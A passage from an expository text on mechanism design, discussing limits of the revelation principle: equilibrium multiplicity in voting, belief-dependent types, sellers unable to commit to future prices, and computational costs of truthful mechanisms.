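Palfrey and Srivastava (1989), in *Mechanism Design with Incomplete Information*, describe a case where no such adjustment works. Three people choose between $a$ and $b$ by majority vote. Each independently prefers $b$ with probability 0.8. Voting honestly is a dominant strategy, but everyone voting for $b$ regardless of preference is also an equilibrium, since no single vote can change the result. In that equilibrium, $b$ wins even when the majority prefers $a$, which happens about 10% of the time.

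Adding messages to the vote can't remove this equilibrium without destroying the honest one. To break it, someone who prefers $a$ would need a message that produces $a$ when the other two act like supporters of $b$. But that person would also send it when the others are honest, because it would produce $a$ whenever both others prefer $b$, which has probability 0.64, while an honest vote produces $a$ with probability only 0.36.

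Palfrey and Srivastava get around this problem by assuming that people avoid *weakly dominated* strategies, meaning those for which some alternative is never worse and sometimes better. Voting for $b$ when you prefer $a$ is such a strategy. They prove that a designer can then make any incentive-compatible rule the only equilibrium outcome, provided that there are at least three participants with private values, nobody is indifferent among all outcomes, and different types rank some pair of outcomes differently.

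Their mechanism asks each participant to report a type, make a second report about themselves or someone else, name a number that can break ties, and request an outcome. Normally only the first reports count. The extra parts ensure that for every lie there is another message that is never worse for the liar and sometimes better. Few designers would run such a mechanism, but it shows that having several equilibria isn't always a reason to give up on a rule.

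The result doesn't extend easily to common values. If all three voters want whatever the majority's private information favours, even this assumption can't rule out the equilibrium in which $b$ always wins. The result also doesn't cover the two traders, both because there are only two of them and because claiming to be strong is not weakly dominated for a weak seller, who profits from it when the buyer admits to being weak.

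*A Revelation Principle for (Boundedly) Bayesian Rationalizable Strategies* (Hammond, 1989) raises a more basic objection. Incentive compatibility is only a necessary condition for reaching an outcome, though people often read the revelation principle as making it sufficient. Honesty may not be the most plausible of several equilibria, and nothing ensures that participants coordinate on any equilibrium. What they do depends on their beliefs about one another, including one another's strategies. Hammond therefore includes those beliefs in each participant's type, which restores the revelation principle, even for people who analyse only a simplified model of the game. But the outcome then depends on beliefs that the designer can hardly know, except when everyone has a dominant strategy.

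### Limited commitment and costly computation

A participant who reports honestly has to trust the operator not to misuse the information. Suppose a seller offers the same buyer one unit of a good today and another tomorrow, and each unit costs nothing to supply. The buyer values a unit at either 20 or 100, with equal probability, and the value is the same on both days. A seller who can commit to future prices charges 100 each day and earns an average of 100 over the two days.

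Now suppose the seller can't commit to tomorrow's price. If every buyer reported honestly today, the seller would charge 100 tomorrow to those who reported 100 and 20 to those who reported 20. Lying would then save a high-value buyer 80 tomorrow, so the seller would have to offer such buyers a price of 20 today to keep them honest. The best the seller can do with fully honest reports is to sell only to high-value buyers today, which earns

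$$\tfrac12(20+100)+\tfrac12(0+20)=70.$$

The seller does better if a quarter of high-value buyers report a value of 20. Among those who report 20, one in five then has a value of 100, which is just enough for the seller to keep tomorrow's price at 100. High-value buyers then gain nothing by lying, so the seller can charge those who report 100 the full 100 today. Average revenue is 37.50 today and 50 tomorrow, or 87.50 in total.

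Helmut Bester and Roland Strausz proved in 2001 that, with a single participant, the seller still needs to consider only mechanisms that ask for a type. Reporting honestly must be one of the participant's best responses, but the participant may do so only some of the time. Laura Doval and Vasiliki Skreta showed in 2022 how to restore full honesty by limiting what the seller learns. In the example, the buyer reports honestly to a device that the seller cannot inspect, and the device passes on a quarter of the reports of 100 as reports of 20. Revenue is again 87.50. The relevant benchmark is therefore the best mechanism with such a device, which may yield less than the best mechanism with full commitment.

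The principle also ignores how much computation and communication a mechanism requires. A bidder for 30 items who may value every combination differently would have to report more than a billion numbers, while in an auction with several rounds they might only have to name the combination they want at the current prices. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed in *Computational Criticisms of the Revelation Principle* (2004) that using several steps can reduce communication and computation from exponential to linear.

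They also constructed settings in which running the best truthful mechanism requires the operator to solve an intractable problem. An untruthful mechanism can shift that problem to a participant, who has to solve it to find their best report. If the participant succeeds, the outcome is as good for the designer as under the best truthful mechanism, and if the participant fails, it is strictly better.
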